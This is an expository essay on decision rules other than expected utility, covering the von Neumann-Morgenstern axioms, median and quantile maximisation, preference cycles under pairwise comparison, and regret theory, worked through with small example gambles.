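# Medians, preference cycles and the independence axiom: decision rules other than expected utility

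## Lotteries, preferences and what expected utility theory requires

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. A person who follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is a probability-weighted average called the option's expected utility, and the person picks the option with the highest one. Philosophers and economists mostly treat this as a theory of rational choice, meaning how people should choose, whether or not they actually choose that way.

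Arithmetic alone gives no reason to favour the average. Someone could instead use the median outcome, the worst outcome, or the average minus a penalty for spread. Participants in a March 2015 thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether that person would be choosing badly, and in what sense. In a few dozen comments, they raised most of the points needed to answer the question.

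### The 2015 exchange

One participant asked why anyone should maximise mean utility rather than median utility. The participant was worried about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that paying has the higher expected utility even if the promise has only a minute chance of being true. Such an unlikely reward doesn't affect the median. But the same participant noticed that maximising the median also rules out some attractive gambles. Someone who followed this rule would turn down a one-dollar ticket with a 20% chance of winning millions, at least if no more such tickets were coming.

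In the first reply, *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2*, Vaniver (2015) wrote that decision theorists define utility as the quantity whose expected value one maximises, so the definition already includes the mean. Vaniver added that expected utility rests on a handful of attractive axioms, and that for each of them one can find a case where a rule that breaks it turns sensible inputs into silly outputs. Another commenter sharpened this point, arguing that any decision procedure either chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function or does something ugly over some finite collection of bets, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

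The median's defender argued that the median is not a mean in disguise and that its preferences cannot run in a circle, because it gives one definite value to every probability distribution. The critic replied with two bets on a single roll of a die, each attractive by its median but unattractive in combination. The defender, however, had meant the median of the possible final outcomes, including the results of all bets already taken, not the median of each bet in isolation. The critic then conceded that a median of whole distributions must give transitive preferences. It violates a different axiom, independence, which the critic allowed was "probably the shakiest" of the set.

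So the dilemma holds only if violating independence counts as ugly in the way that having cyclic preferences does. Most of the later argument is about whether it should. Stuart Armstrong (2015) discussed the median proposal on the same forum that September, in *Median utility rather than mean*. A later essay there, *Against Expected Utility*, defended the proposal by rejecting independence outright.

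### Lotteries, medians and three gambles

In decision theory, a lottery is an option with a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. A statistic is any number that one can compute from a lottery's whole distribution. Examples are the mean, which for this lottery is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180, and the variance, which measures spread.

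Quantiles are statistics too. For a number t between 0 and 1, the t-quantile is the lowest outcome x such that the chance of getting x or less is at least t. The median is the case t = 1/2. In the encyclopedia's lottery the chance of getting $100 or less is exactly one half, so the median is $100. (Many textbooks would accept any figure between $100 and $200 in a tie like this. The word "lowest" in the definition settles ties downwards, and what matters is to settle them the same way every time.)

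A lottery can have a median even if it has no finite mean. In the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter of 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each length the game can have adds $1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. The median is $2, because the game ends on the first toss half the time.

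Three small lotteries will serve as a running example. Their outcomes are amounts of something the chooser wants more of, and knowing the result of one lottery doesn't help predict the result of another.

| | Pays | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 4 with chance 2/3, 1 with chance 1/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble B | 3 for sure | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble C | 5 with chance 1/3, 2 with chance 2/3 | 3 | 2 |

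All three gambles have a mean payoff of 3 (8/3 + 1/3 for Gamble A and 5/3 + 4/3 for Gamble C), but their medians differ. Gamble A has only a one-third chance of paying 1 or less, so its median is 4. Gamble C has a two-thirds chance of paying 2 or less, so its median is 2. Someone who ranks gambles by mean payoff is therefore indifferent among the three, while someone who ranks them by median payoff prefers A to B and B to C.

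### The four axioms

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took a person's preferences among lotteries as given and worked out which patterns of preference an expected-utility formula could reproduce. They did not start by assuming that people ought to maximise expected utility. The notation X ≽ Y means that the person finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means that they strictly prefer X, and X ~ Y means that they are indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and otherwise Z, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries. The preferences must satisfy the following conditions.

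*Completeness* requires that a person can compare any two lotteries: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. This is a stronger requirement than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and questions whether a rational person must have a view.

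*Transitivity* requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. This rules out cycles of strict preference, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Some philosophers think cycles can be reasonable when different features matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on looks, and end up with a cycle. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

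*Continuity* requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z for some probability p. Mixing the best and the worst of the three in the right proportions gives something exactly as good as the middle one. It follows that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the risk. For example, many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

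*Independence* requires that, for every Z and every p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. If X is preferable to Y, a chance of X is preferable to an equal chance of Y, provided that what happens otherwise is the same in both cases. The idea is that a person comparing two lotteries can ignore whatever the lotteries have in common.

Presentations of the independence axiom often replace its "if and only if" with only the half that runs from X and Y to the mixtures, which is too weak to guarantee that an expected-utility formula exists. Suppose someone is indifferent between all lotteries that give any chance of a prize, and prefers each of them to certainly getting nothing. This person satisfies the half-axiom and the other three conditions, but no expected-utility formula fits their preferences, because any such formula that puts the prize above nothing must also put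 a 90% chance of it above a 10% chance.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning each outcome a real number, such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). EU(X) is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … over the outcomes of X. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

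The three gambles show how the proof constructs u. Their lowest payoff is 1 and their highest is 5, so we set u(1) = 0 and u(5) = 1. By continuity, for each payoff in between, there is some chance of getting 5, and otherwise 1, that the person likes just as much. Suppose the person is indifferent between a sure 2 and a 35% chance of 5, between a sure 3 and a 60% chance, and between a sure 4 and an 80% chance. These chances become the utilities, so u(2) = 0.35, u(3) = 0.6 and u(4) = 0.8.

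Now independence does its work. It allows us to swap each payoff inside a gamble for the matching chance of 5 without making the gamble any better or worse in the person's eyes. Gamble A turns into a two-thirds chance of an 80% chance of 5, which is a 53% chance of 5 and otherwise 1. Gamble B turns into a 60% chance. Gamble C turns into a 57% chance (1/3 plus two-thirds of 0.35). All three are now lotteries over the same two payoffs, and independence also implies that the person prefers whichever gives the better odds of 5. So the order is B, then C, then A, and the percentages that settle it are the expected utilities. (The calculation takes for granted that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery it boils down to.)

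The person is not indifferent among the gambles, although their mean payoffs are equal. Expected utility theory does not require anyone to maximise average money, average lives saved or the average of any other quantity fixed in advance. Someone who had matched the payoffs with different chances would have had different utilities, and might have ranked the gambles differently.

The theorem's axioms concern single choices, and the proof holds even for a person who will only ever make one. The median's defender in 2015 held that expected utility makes sense because wins and losses cancel out over infinitely many bets, and that the case for it weakens when the bets are few. Some people have made that argument for expected utility, but the theorem does not depend on it.

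The theorem establishes that people satisfy the four axioms exactly when their preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. If someone breaks one, the theorem implies only that no utility function will reproduce all of that person's preferences, and he or she may reasonably ask what is wrong with that. Any answer has to come from outside the theorem. Some authors find each axiom obvious once they understand it. Others appeal to what happens to people who break one, often using a money pump or a Dutch book. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off than refusing them all would have. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces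 the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey about people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

### The median of what?

The way the theorem defines utility supports Vaniver's opening reply. The theorem derives utilities from a person's choices among lotteries, so the 0.6 assigned to a payoff of 3 only records which gamble the person would accept in exchange for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". It would be strange to derive these numbers from someone's preferences and then advise that person to maximise median utility. The numbers exist only because the person already ranks lotteries by mean utility, and following the advice would overturn the preferences that produced them.

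This is a good objection to one way of putting the median proposal, but a defender of medians can get the value of outcomes from somewhere else. *Against Expected Utility* starts from the number of lives saved. Philosophers disagree about whether any such source is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constructivists, for whom preferences define a person's utilities, from realists, who think there can be other evidence of them, such as introspection. A median rule that needed a full numerical scale of value would depend on the realist view.

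Comparing gambles by their medians requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose someone ranks four outcomes, and we label them 0, 2, 4 and 5 from worst to best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of the outcomes labelled 2 and 4 with an even chance of those labelled 0 and 5. The means are 3 and 2.5. But the labels show only the order, so we could just as well label the best outcome 10. The means would then be 3 and 5, which reverses the comparison. The medians are 2 and 0 under both labellings. Any relabelling that keeps the order of the outcomes also keeps the order of the medians, so the three gambles rank A, B, C whether we take medians of the payoffs or of the utilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.35.

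The median rule therefore requires only a ranking of outcomes, so its defenders can avoid most of the dispute over what utility is. For the same reason, the size of a loss can have no effect on how the rule ranks a gamble. Gamble A pays 1 a third of the time, and its median would still be 4 if that 1 were replaced by bankruptcy.

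## Why ranking options by their medians cannot produce a cycle

The median rule ignores the size of a loss, which may be a serious fault, but it can't make anyone's preferences cyclic. The median rule's defender asserted this in 2015, and the proof takes a few lines.

A single-number rule scores each option independently of the alternatives and ranks options by score. If V(X) is the score of X, then X ≽ Y exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y). If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then V(X) ≥ V(Y) ≥ V(Z), so X ≽ Z. A cycle of strict preferences among A, B and C would require V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The rule also satisfies completeness, because for any two scores, one is at least as large as the other.

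Nothing here depends on what V measures. The proof works for expected utility and for the median, and it would work for the number of letters in an option's name. It does depend on Gamble A having the same score whether the alternative is Gamble B or Gamble C. (A rule that looks at the median of the difference between two options has no such score, and it can cycle.)

The three gambles show that many different rankings pass the test. Gamble A has a variance of 2, because its payoff is 1 above the mean two-thirds of the time and 2 below it one-third of the time. Gamble C also has a variance of 2, and Gamble B has none.

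| | 0.25-quantile | Median | 0.75-quantile | Average of these three | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gamble B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Every column gives a transitive ranking, though the median puts A first, the 0.25-quantile puts B first and the 0.75-quantile puts C first. Mean minus variance also puts B first, with A and C tied. Transitivity is a weak requirement, and a rule can satisfy it while rejecting a free chance of a gain. Under mean minus variance, a free ticket with an even chance of paying 4 or nothing has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. Having no ticket scores 0, so someone who followed the rule would prefer that.

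Stuart Armstrong (2015) proposed using the average of several quantiles in *Mean of quantiles*. This average is also a single number, so ranking options by it cannot produce a cycle. For these gambles, the average of the quantiles at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 equals the mean payoff, because one level happens to fall in each third of the distribution. As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, their average approaches the mean, if there is one.

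Armstrong's proposal avoids cycles because it averages the quantiles, giving each gamble a score before any comparison. Comparing gambles by a majority vote among the three quantiles can produce a cycle, even though each quantile on its own gives a transitive ranking. Suppose gamble A beats B on the median and the 0.75-quantile, B beats C on the 0.25-quantile and the median, and C beats A on the 0.25-quantile and the 0.75-quantile. The majority vote then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

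### When the median is an interval

Every lottery so far has had exactly one median because we settled ties downwards. Without that convention, we could reasonably say that the median of a coin toss paying 5 on heads and 2 on tails is the whole interval from 2 to 5.

The natural way to compare intervals is to prefer X to Y when all of X's interval lies above all of Y's. Strict preference is still transitive, because if the bottom of X's interval is above the top of Y's, and the bottom of Y's is above the top of Z's, then the bottom of X's is above the top of Z's. But indifference is no longer transitive. The coin toss's interval contains both 3 and 4, so the chooser is indifferent between the toss and each of Gambles A and B, yet prefers A to B. This breaks the transitivity axiom, since B is at least as good as the toss and the toss is at least as good as A, but B is not at least as good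 as A. Someone willing to swap options they are indifferent between could trade A for the toss, then the toss for B, and end up with an option they like less than A.

Any fixed convention that turns the interval back into a number solves this. The toss scores 2 by the lower median, which ranks it below Gambles A and B, and 5 by the upper median, which ranks it above them. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) also mentions defining the quantile as a function of the interval's two ends. The obvious candidate is the midpoint, 3.5, but a midpoint requires a numerical scale. If we relabelled the best outcome 10 instead of 5, the midpoint would rise to 6 and the toss would overtake Gamble A. A rule meant to use only the order of outcomes should therefore use either the lower or the upper median.

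Using one end of the median interval as the median treats gains and losses slightly differently. If the toss costs the player 5 or 2 instead of paying those amounts, its lower median changes from 2 to −5, not to −2. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, prove that the median interval is the smallest interval-valued statistic that transforms in the same way as the outcomes under every continuous rescaling, including those that reverse their order. The asymmetry affects only lotteries whose probability splits exactly in half, which are uncommon outside coin-toss examples.

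### Quantile maximisation as a theory

A commenter under Armstrong's post asked why anyone should start from scratch when there was already a large literature on summary statistics. Economists had been studying this decision rule for almost thirty years. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the working paper behind a 1988 article, Manski (1986) asked whether a reasonable person could choose under uncertainty using only the order of their utilities and not the sizes. One of his answers was to fix a number t between 0 and 1 and choose the option whose utility has the highest t-quantile. Manski accepted any behaviour as rational if it fitted some preference ordering over probability distributions. By that standard expected utility is one model among others, and he did not argue that quantiles were better.

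He offered an interpretation that makes the rule look less arbitrary. Suppose a person must forecast a lottery's result with a single number and is penalised for being wrong. The best forecast is the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. The 0.25-quantile is best if the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount. Under this interpretation, people who maximise means and people who maximise medians both rank options by their best forecasts, but they penalise errors differently.

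The choice of t also expresses an attitude to risk, which in expected utility theory comes from the curvature of the utility function. Manski calls one lottery riskier than another if their cumulative distributions cross once, so that its low results are worse and its high results are better. If someone with a low t finds the riskier lottery at least as good, so does anyone with a higher t. People with the lowest t judge an option only by its worst possible outcome, and those with the highest t only by its best.

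Later researchers found that quantiles differ from all other scores one could give a distribution in how they respond to rescaling. If we square the payoffs of Gamble A, it pays 16 or 1. Its median is squared too, going from 4 to 16, but its mean goes from 3 to 11, not 9. Fadina and colleagues describe a 2009 theorem by Chambers, which states that the lower quantiles are the only scores that meet three conditions: they change in step with every strictly increasing continuous rescaling, they never fall when a distribution improves, and they satisfy a technical continuity requirement. Fadina and colleagues then show that the first condition is enough in a stronger form. If a score depends only on the distribution and changes in step with every continuous rescaling that never reverses the order of two outcomes, including those that merge outcomes, then it is a quantile.

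They also prove a version about preferences, which resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose a person's preferences are complete and transitive and depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, and that the person finds every lottery equally as good as some sure amount. Suppose also that if X is at least as good as Y, it stays so after any such rescaling of both. Then the person maximises some quantile, minimises one, or is indifferent among all lotteries. The rescaling condition replaces the independence axiom of the older theorem. So someone persuaded that only the order of outcomes should matter has as principled a case for using quantiles as someone who accepts independence has for using expected utility.

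Both of these theorems take the probabilities as given. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) instead derives a person's probabilities from their choices among actions whose results depend on the state of the world. The first of its five axioms requires an ordinary preference ordering. The central axiom requires each action to have a pivotal event. Results outside that event can change without affecting the choice, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal result and the worse ones stay no better than it. For a median maximiser, the pivotal event for Gamble A is that it pays 4.

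The usual way to derive a person's probabilities is to ask which of two events they would rather bet on. But a median maximiser is indifferent between a 30% chance of a prize and a 20% chance, since the median result of either bet is no prize. Rostek solves this by adding to both events a third that overlaps with neither and has a probability of, say, 25%. The enlarged events have probabilities of 55% and 45%, which lie on either side of one half, so the person's choice reveals which event they consider more likely. Whenever t is strictly between 0 and 1, the axioms yield a unique t and a unique set of probabilities.

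A rule that needs only a ranking of outcomes can handle cases in which numbers would be arbitrary, such as Rostek's examples of careers and letter grades. To rank gambles over grades by expected utility, someone must first decide how the gap between an A and a B compares with the gap between a B and a C, and that decision could determine the ranking. As the St. Petersburg game showed, a lottery can have a median without a finite mean. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes that expected utility can also be undefined when utility is unbounded and extreme values are too common. Rostek warns that people who care about the spread of outcomes, or about diversifying their investments, should not use the rule.

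### Whether people maximise quantiles

In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) tested whether the rule describes the behaviour of 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each student made 242 choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6 or $10, and a riskier one, which paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices and $2 or $24 in the other half. The probabilities varied in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers fitted two models to each student's choices. In one, the student maximised some t-quantile, and in the other, the expected value of x^γ, where x is the payoff. Each model had one number to estimate, t or γ.

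The quantile model predicted more of the choices for 19 to 25 of the students, depending on how the researchers converted predicted probabilities into predicted choices. Expected utility did better for 35 to 40 students. The average estimate of t was 0.42, which implies slightly more cautious choices than ranking by the median.

In the second part, students chose a rule and a computer applied it for them. The expected-utility rules maximised their average earnings, the average square root of their earnings or the average square of their earnings. The quantile rules maximised the amount they had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Over eight rounds, 19 students chose a quantile rule at least five times, 29 chose an expected-utility rule at least five times, and 13 chose each type four times. Average earnings was the most popular expected-utility rule, and the median (the 50% rule)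 was the most popular quantile rule. The published version, *Do people maximize quantiles?* (2022), reports that the quantile model outperformed expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure.

These are respectable figures for a rule that most economists had ignored, but the two models were closer than a count of winners suggests, with success rates that differed by about one percentage point on average. The researchers also acknowledge that a more flexible utility function might have done better than x^γ.

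The change in the top prize is more informative. Someone who maximises a fixed quantile should choose identically whether the prize is $16 or $24, because both exceed anything the safer lottery pays. The students chose the riskier lottery more often when its prize was $24, so as a group they took the size of the prize into account. But they responded less than a fixed γ would predict. The estimated γ fell from about 1 to about 0.8 when the prize went up, while the estimated t hardly changed. These results don't bear on whether people ought to maximise quantiles, but they make it harder to dismiss the rule as one nobody would use.

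### What a transitive rule can still get wrong

Defenders of the median often cite Pascal's mugging. Suppose a mugger asks for $10 in exchange for a promised reward, and the victim puts the chance that the promise is true at one in a trillion. If utility is proportional to value, paying has the higher expected utility once the reward is worth more than $10 trillion, and the mugger can promise any amount. *Against Expected Utility* adds that there may be infinitely many hypotheses, each less likely than the last, whose promised rewards grow faster than their probabilities shrink. In that case expected utility doesn't converge and can't be used to choose.

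Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to pay the mugger, because it allows utility functions with an upper limit. If the value of rewards is capped, a small enough chance of any reward is not worth $10. *Against Expected Utility* objects that such a limit discounts large rewards even when they are nearly certain. With a limit of around 1,000 lives, saving 2,000 people is hardly better than saving 1,000, so an agent would not accept a 1% risk to 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving 2,000. A commenter fairly replied that this limit was far too low. A higher limit would remove this example, but a similar one would arise near the new limit.

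The median rule rejects the mugger because it ignores unlikely events, but some unlikely events are worth worrying about. Suppose a family's $300,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down this year. The median result is that they keep the house whether or not they insure it, but with insurance they have also paid a premium. If they maximised the median, they would therefore refuse full cover even for one dollar, although their expected loss is $3,000. They would still refuse if the risk were 49%, but once it reached 50% they would pay almost any premium below $300,000.

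Choosing a lower quantile leads to the opposite mistake. A family that maximised the 0.005-quantile would pay nearly $300,000 to insure against the 1% risk, because it would consider only the outcome in which the fire happens. Rostek worked out how quantile maximisers would choose among fairly priced contracts in a stylised model of Medicare Part D, the US federal prescription-drug insurance programme. Only those who judge an option by its worst outcome would insure fully, and some people would buy no cover. Expected utility theory predicts that everyone who is averse to risk would buy full cover.

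Averaging many quantiles does better. With a hundred of them, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, a 1% chance of fire affects exactly one, so the policy is worth a hundredth of $300,000, or $3,000, which is the expected loss. The mugger's promise affects none of them, but neither would a 0.4% chance of fire, so someone has to decide which risks are too small to count. Averaging also needs a numerical scale, so the rule gives up the advantage of relying on order alone. Armstrong defended the median differently, by applying it to a lifetime of decisions together, so that many small risks add up to one that affects the middle of the distribution.

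Manski was more troubled by ties. Suppose we change Gamble A so that it pays 0 instead of 1 whenever it fails to pay 4. The altered gamble is never better than the original and is worse a third of the time, yet both have a median of 4, so the median rule ranks them equally. Manski proved that a quantile maximiser never strictly prefers the worse option in such a pair, but may be indifferent, which he thought unreasonable. He proposed breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on, as a dictionary orders words that begin with the same letter. The 0.25-quantile is 1 for the original gamble and 0 for the altered one, so the original ranks higher. Preferences remain transitive because dictionary order is transitive.

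This repair doesn't help the family with the house. With it, they would accept a free policy, since that leaves the median unchanged and improves some lower quantile. But even a one-dollar premium lowers the median, so there is no tie to break, and they would still refuse the policy.

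## How comparing options two at a time produces cycles

The median ranks Gambles A, B and C without a cycle because each gamble's median is the same whatever it is compared with. People often compare two options directly instead, by working out how much better or worse off they would be with one than with the other and judging the difference. A rule that compares two options directly is called a pairwise rule. Pairwise rules can produce cycles, and one that uses the median of the difference does so for these three gambles.

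### The median of a difference

Suppose someone chooses between Gambles A and B by taking the median of A's payoff minus B's. B always pays 3, so the difference is +1 when A pays 4, which happens two-thirds of the time, and −2 when A pays 1. The median difference is +1, so the person chooses A. By the same method, the person chooses B over Gamble C, because B's payoff minus C's is +1 when C pays 2, which happens two-thirds of the time, and −2 when C pays 5.

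Comparing C with A takes four cases, because both payoffs vary.

| C pays | A pays | Chance | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2/9 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/9 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/9 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/9 | +1 |

C pays more than A in every case except the third, so it has a 5/9 chance of paying more, and the median difference is again +1. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although the gambles' own medians are 4, 3 and 2.

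Comparing means can't produce a cycle, because the mean of a difference always equals the difference between the means (all three mean differences here are 0). So people who maximise expected utility make the same choice whether they score each option separately or average the difference in utility between the two. With medians, the two methods can give different rankings. The median of A is 2 higher than the median of C, but the median of the difference, A's payoff minus C's, is −1.

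A median difference is positive exactly when the first option has a better than even chance of paying more. The person therefore chooses the option that will probably pay more, regardless of the size of the difference. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a setting where that makes sense. Three investment portfolios have the payoffs of Gambles A, B and C in millions of dollars, and there is a reward for picking whichever of two portfolios earns more over the following year. Anyone who wants only the reward should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula published the paradox in 1959. In one of their examples, a randomly selected steel bar of the first kind is usually stronger than one of the second kind, one of the second is usually stronger than one of the third, and one of the third is usually stronger than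 one of the first.

A cycle can arise even among options with identical distributions. Suppose the payoffs of X, Y and Z depend on which of three equally likely states of the world occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Y pays more than X in states 1 and 2, Z pays more than Y in states 1 and 3, and X pays more than Z in states 2 and 3. In each comparison the winner pays 1 more in two states and 2 less in the third, so the median difference is +1. But each option pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances, so any rule that scores a distribution must rank them equally. A pairwise rule separates them because it also depends on which payoffs occur in the same state.

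If we think of the three states as voters, this is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the 18th century. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with three voters who rank three candidates a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two voters put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. Deciding between gambles by a majority vote among their quantiles can produce cycles for the same reason.

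### How strong the preferences in a cycle can be

Suppose the three gambles keep their payoffs, but A pays 4 with chance p and C pays 2 with the same chance p. Then A beats B and B beats C, each with chance p. A beats C only when A pays 4 and C pays 2, which has chance p², so C beats A with chance 1 − p². At p = 2/3 this is 5/9. Raising p makes the first two wins more likely and the third less likely. The three chances are equal when p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

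No other three independent lotteries can do better, because in any such cycle at least one option beats the next with a chance of no more than 0.618. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023) collects several proofs of this. In a related result, Trybula showed that if the chance that A beats B times the chance that B beats C is at least one half, C has at most an even chance of beating A. For our gambles the product is 4/9, just low enough to allow a cycle.

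The limit rises as cycles get longer, to 2/3 for four options and towards 3/4 for very many. So someone who preferred one option to another only when it had more than a 75% chance of turning out better could never have a cycle of strict preferences among independent lotteries. But they would have no preference between most pairs of options, and this kind of indifference isn't transitive.

Even that protection disappears if the options depend on the same events, as X, Y and Z do. In any one state, all the options except one can beat the next one round the circle, but never all of them. Three options can therefore each beat the next in two states out of three, and twelve options can each do so in eleven out of twelve. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, ask readers to imagine two options ranked on a dozen equally important features, with one ahead on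 eleven. A person who always judged the option ahead on eleven to be better could end up with a cycle among twelve options, even though that judgement is very tempting.

Cycles also need lopsided distributions. If two independent lotteries are each symmetric around a central value, the difference between them is symmetric around the gap between those values. The median difference then has the same sign as the gap, so choosing the probable winner means choosing the option with the higher centre, and ranking options by a single number cannot produce a cycle. This applies to symmetric distributions such as the normal and the uniform. Cycles are also impossible among independent lotteries whose distributions differ only by a shift up or down. Gambles A and C are lopsided in opposite directions. A usually pays a little more than its mean and sometimes much less, while C usually pays a little less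 than its mean and sometimes much more.

How often randomly generated options form cycles depends heavily on how they are generated. Suppose we number the faces of many-sided dice at random with whole numbers from 1 up to the number of sides, and keep only dice whose faces average to the midpoint of that range. The Polymath project, an online collaboration of mathematicians, proved that the chance of three such dice forming a cycle approaches one quarter as the number of sides grows, the highest possible for dice drawn at random. But Hazła and colleagues proved that this chance falls to zero for almost any continuous distribution of face values other than the uniform one, even if all the dice have the same average. Without the condition on averages, cycles become very rare for uniform dice too, because the die with the higher total nearly always wins.

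Medical researchers use pairwise comparisons to report results, and developers of language models use similar win rates in training. To calculate a win ratio in a clinical trial, researchers pair every patient in one group with every patient in another, then divide the number of pairs in which the first group's patient did better by the number in which the second group's patient did. Demler and Demler calculated win ratios for survival time in a trial with 25,371 participants and found a cycle among its four treatment groups. All four ratios were very close to 1, so chance differences between the groups might explain the cycle. They also point out that a larger trial would not necessarily remove a cycle, because the underlying survival distributions can themselves form one.

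### Treating near-ties as ties

Another kind of pairwise rule uses ordinary medians but treats close medians as tied. For example, someone might prefer the option with the higher median unless the medians are less than 1 apart, in which case they prefer the option with the lower variance.

| | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Option D | 10 | 1 |
| Option E | 10.8 | 2 |
| Option F | 11.6 | 3 |

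The medians of D and E are 0.8 apart, so the person chooses by variance and prefers D to E. The person prefers E to F for the same reason. But the medians of D and F are 1.6 apart, so the person chooses by median and prefers F to D, which completes a cycle.

Manski's dictionary method avoids cycles by treating only exact ties as ties. If near-ties also count, small gaps that a person ignores one at a time can add up to a gap they don't ignore.

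One obvious way to remove the cycle is to round every median down to a whole number before comparing. D and E then both count as 10 and F as 11, so the order is F, D, E. But 10.99 and 11.01 now count as different, while 10.01 and 10.99 count as the same. Another obvious way is to subtract some multiple of the variance from the median, which gives each option a single score. The person then has to decide how much variance matters, because subtracting half of it puts F first and subtracting all of it puts D first.

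Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example of a tolerance rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ score, unless the scores are within three points of each other, in which case the employer chooses the one with more experience. An applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience then beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and no experience. But the applicant with 120 beats the one with 115, because their scores are five points apart. Tversky found people who seemed to use a rule like this, and he was able to predict their cycles.

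He didn't think they were irrational, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree. They compare the rule to rounding in arithmetic, which also sometimes gives wrong answers. In this example, hiring by IQ score alone would avoid cycles, and the two rules give different answers only for applicants who are close. The shortcut is therefore worth using if it saves enough effort to make up for an occasional cycle. This defence of the rule is reasonable, but it treats the cycles as errors that the person puts up with.

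### Regret theory

Regret theory gives a deeper reason for comparing options in pairs. David Bell proposed it in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, working independently of him. According to the theory, people feel regret when they know they could have had a larger payoff and rejoice when they know they could have had a smaller one, and they take these feelings into account when they choose.

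A function ψ(x, y) measures how someone feels about getting x when the rejected option would have paid y. It is positive if x is larger than y, and swapping x and y changes only its sign. To compare two options, the person multiplies the value of ψ in each state by the state's probability and adds the products. They prefer the first option if the total is positive. If ψ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, this is expected utility theory. If ψ is +1 for every win and −1 for every loss, however large, this is the rule of choosing the probable winner.

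Options X, Y and Z show how departing from expected utility can produce a preference cycle. When the person compares Y with X, the total is (1/3)[ψ(2, 1) + ψ(3, 2) − ψ(3, 1)]. Comparing Z with Y, or X with Z, gives the same total because the same three terms appear in a different order. If the total is positive, the person prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. If it is negative, all three preferences are reversed. Regret theorists usually assume the total is negative, because they think one large disappointment hurts more than two small ones that add up to the same amount.

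To avoid both cycles, the person's ψ(3, 1) must equal ψ(3, 2) + ψ(2, 1). The same argument works for any three payoffs, so ψ(x, 0) must equal ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, 0). If we write u(x) for ψ(x, 0), this becomes ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so the person is maximising expected utility.

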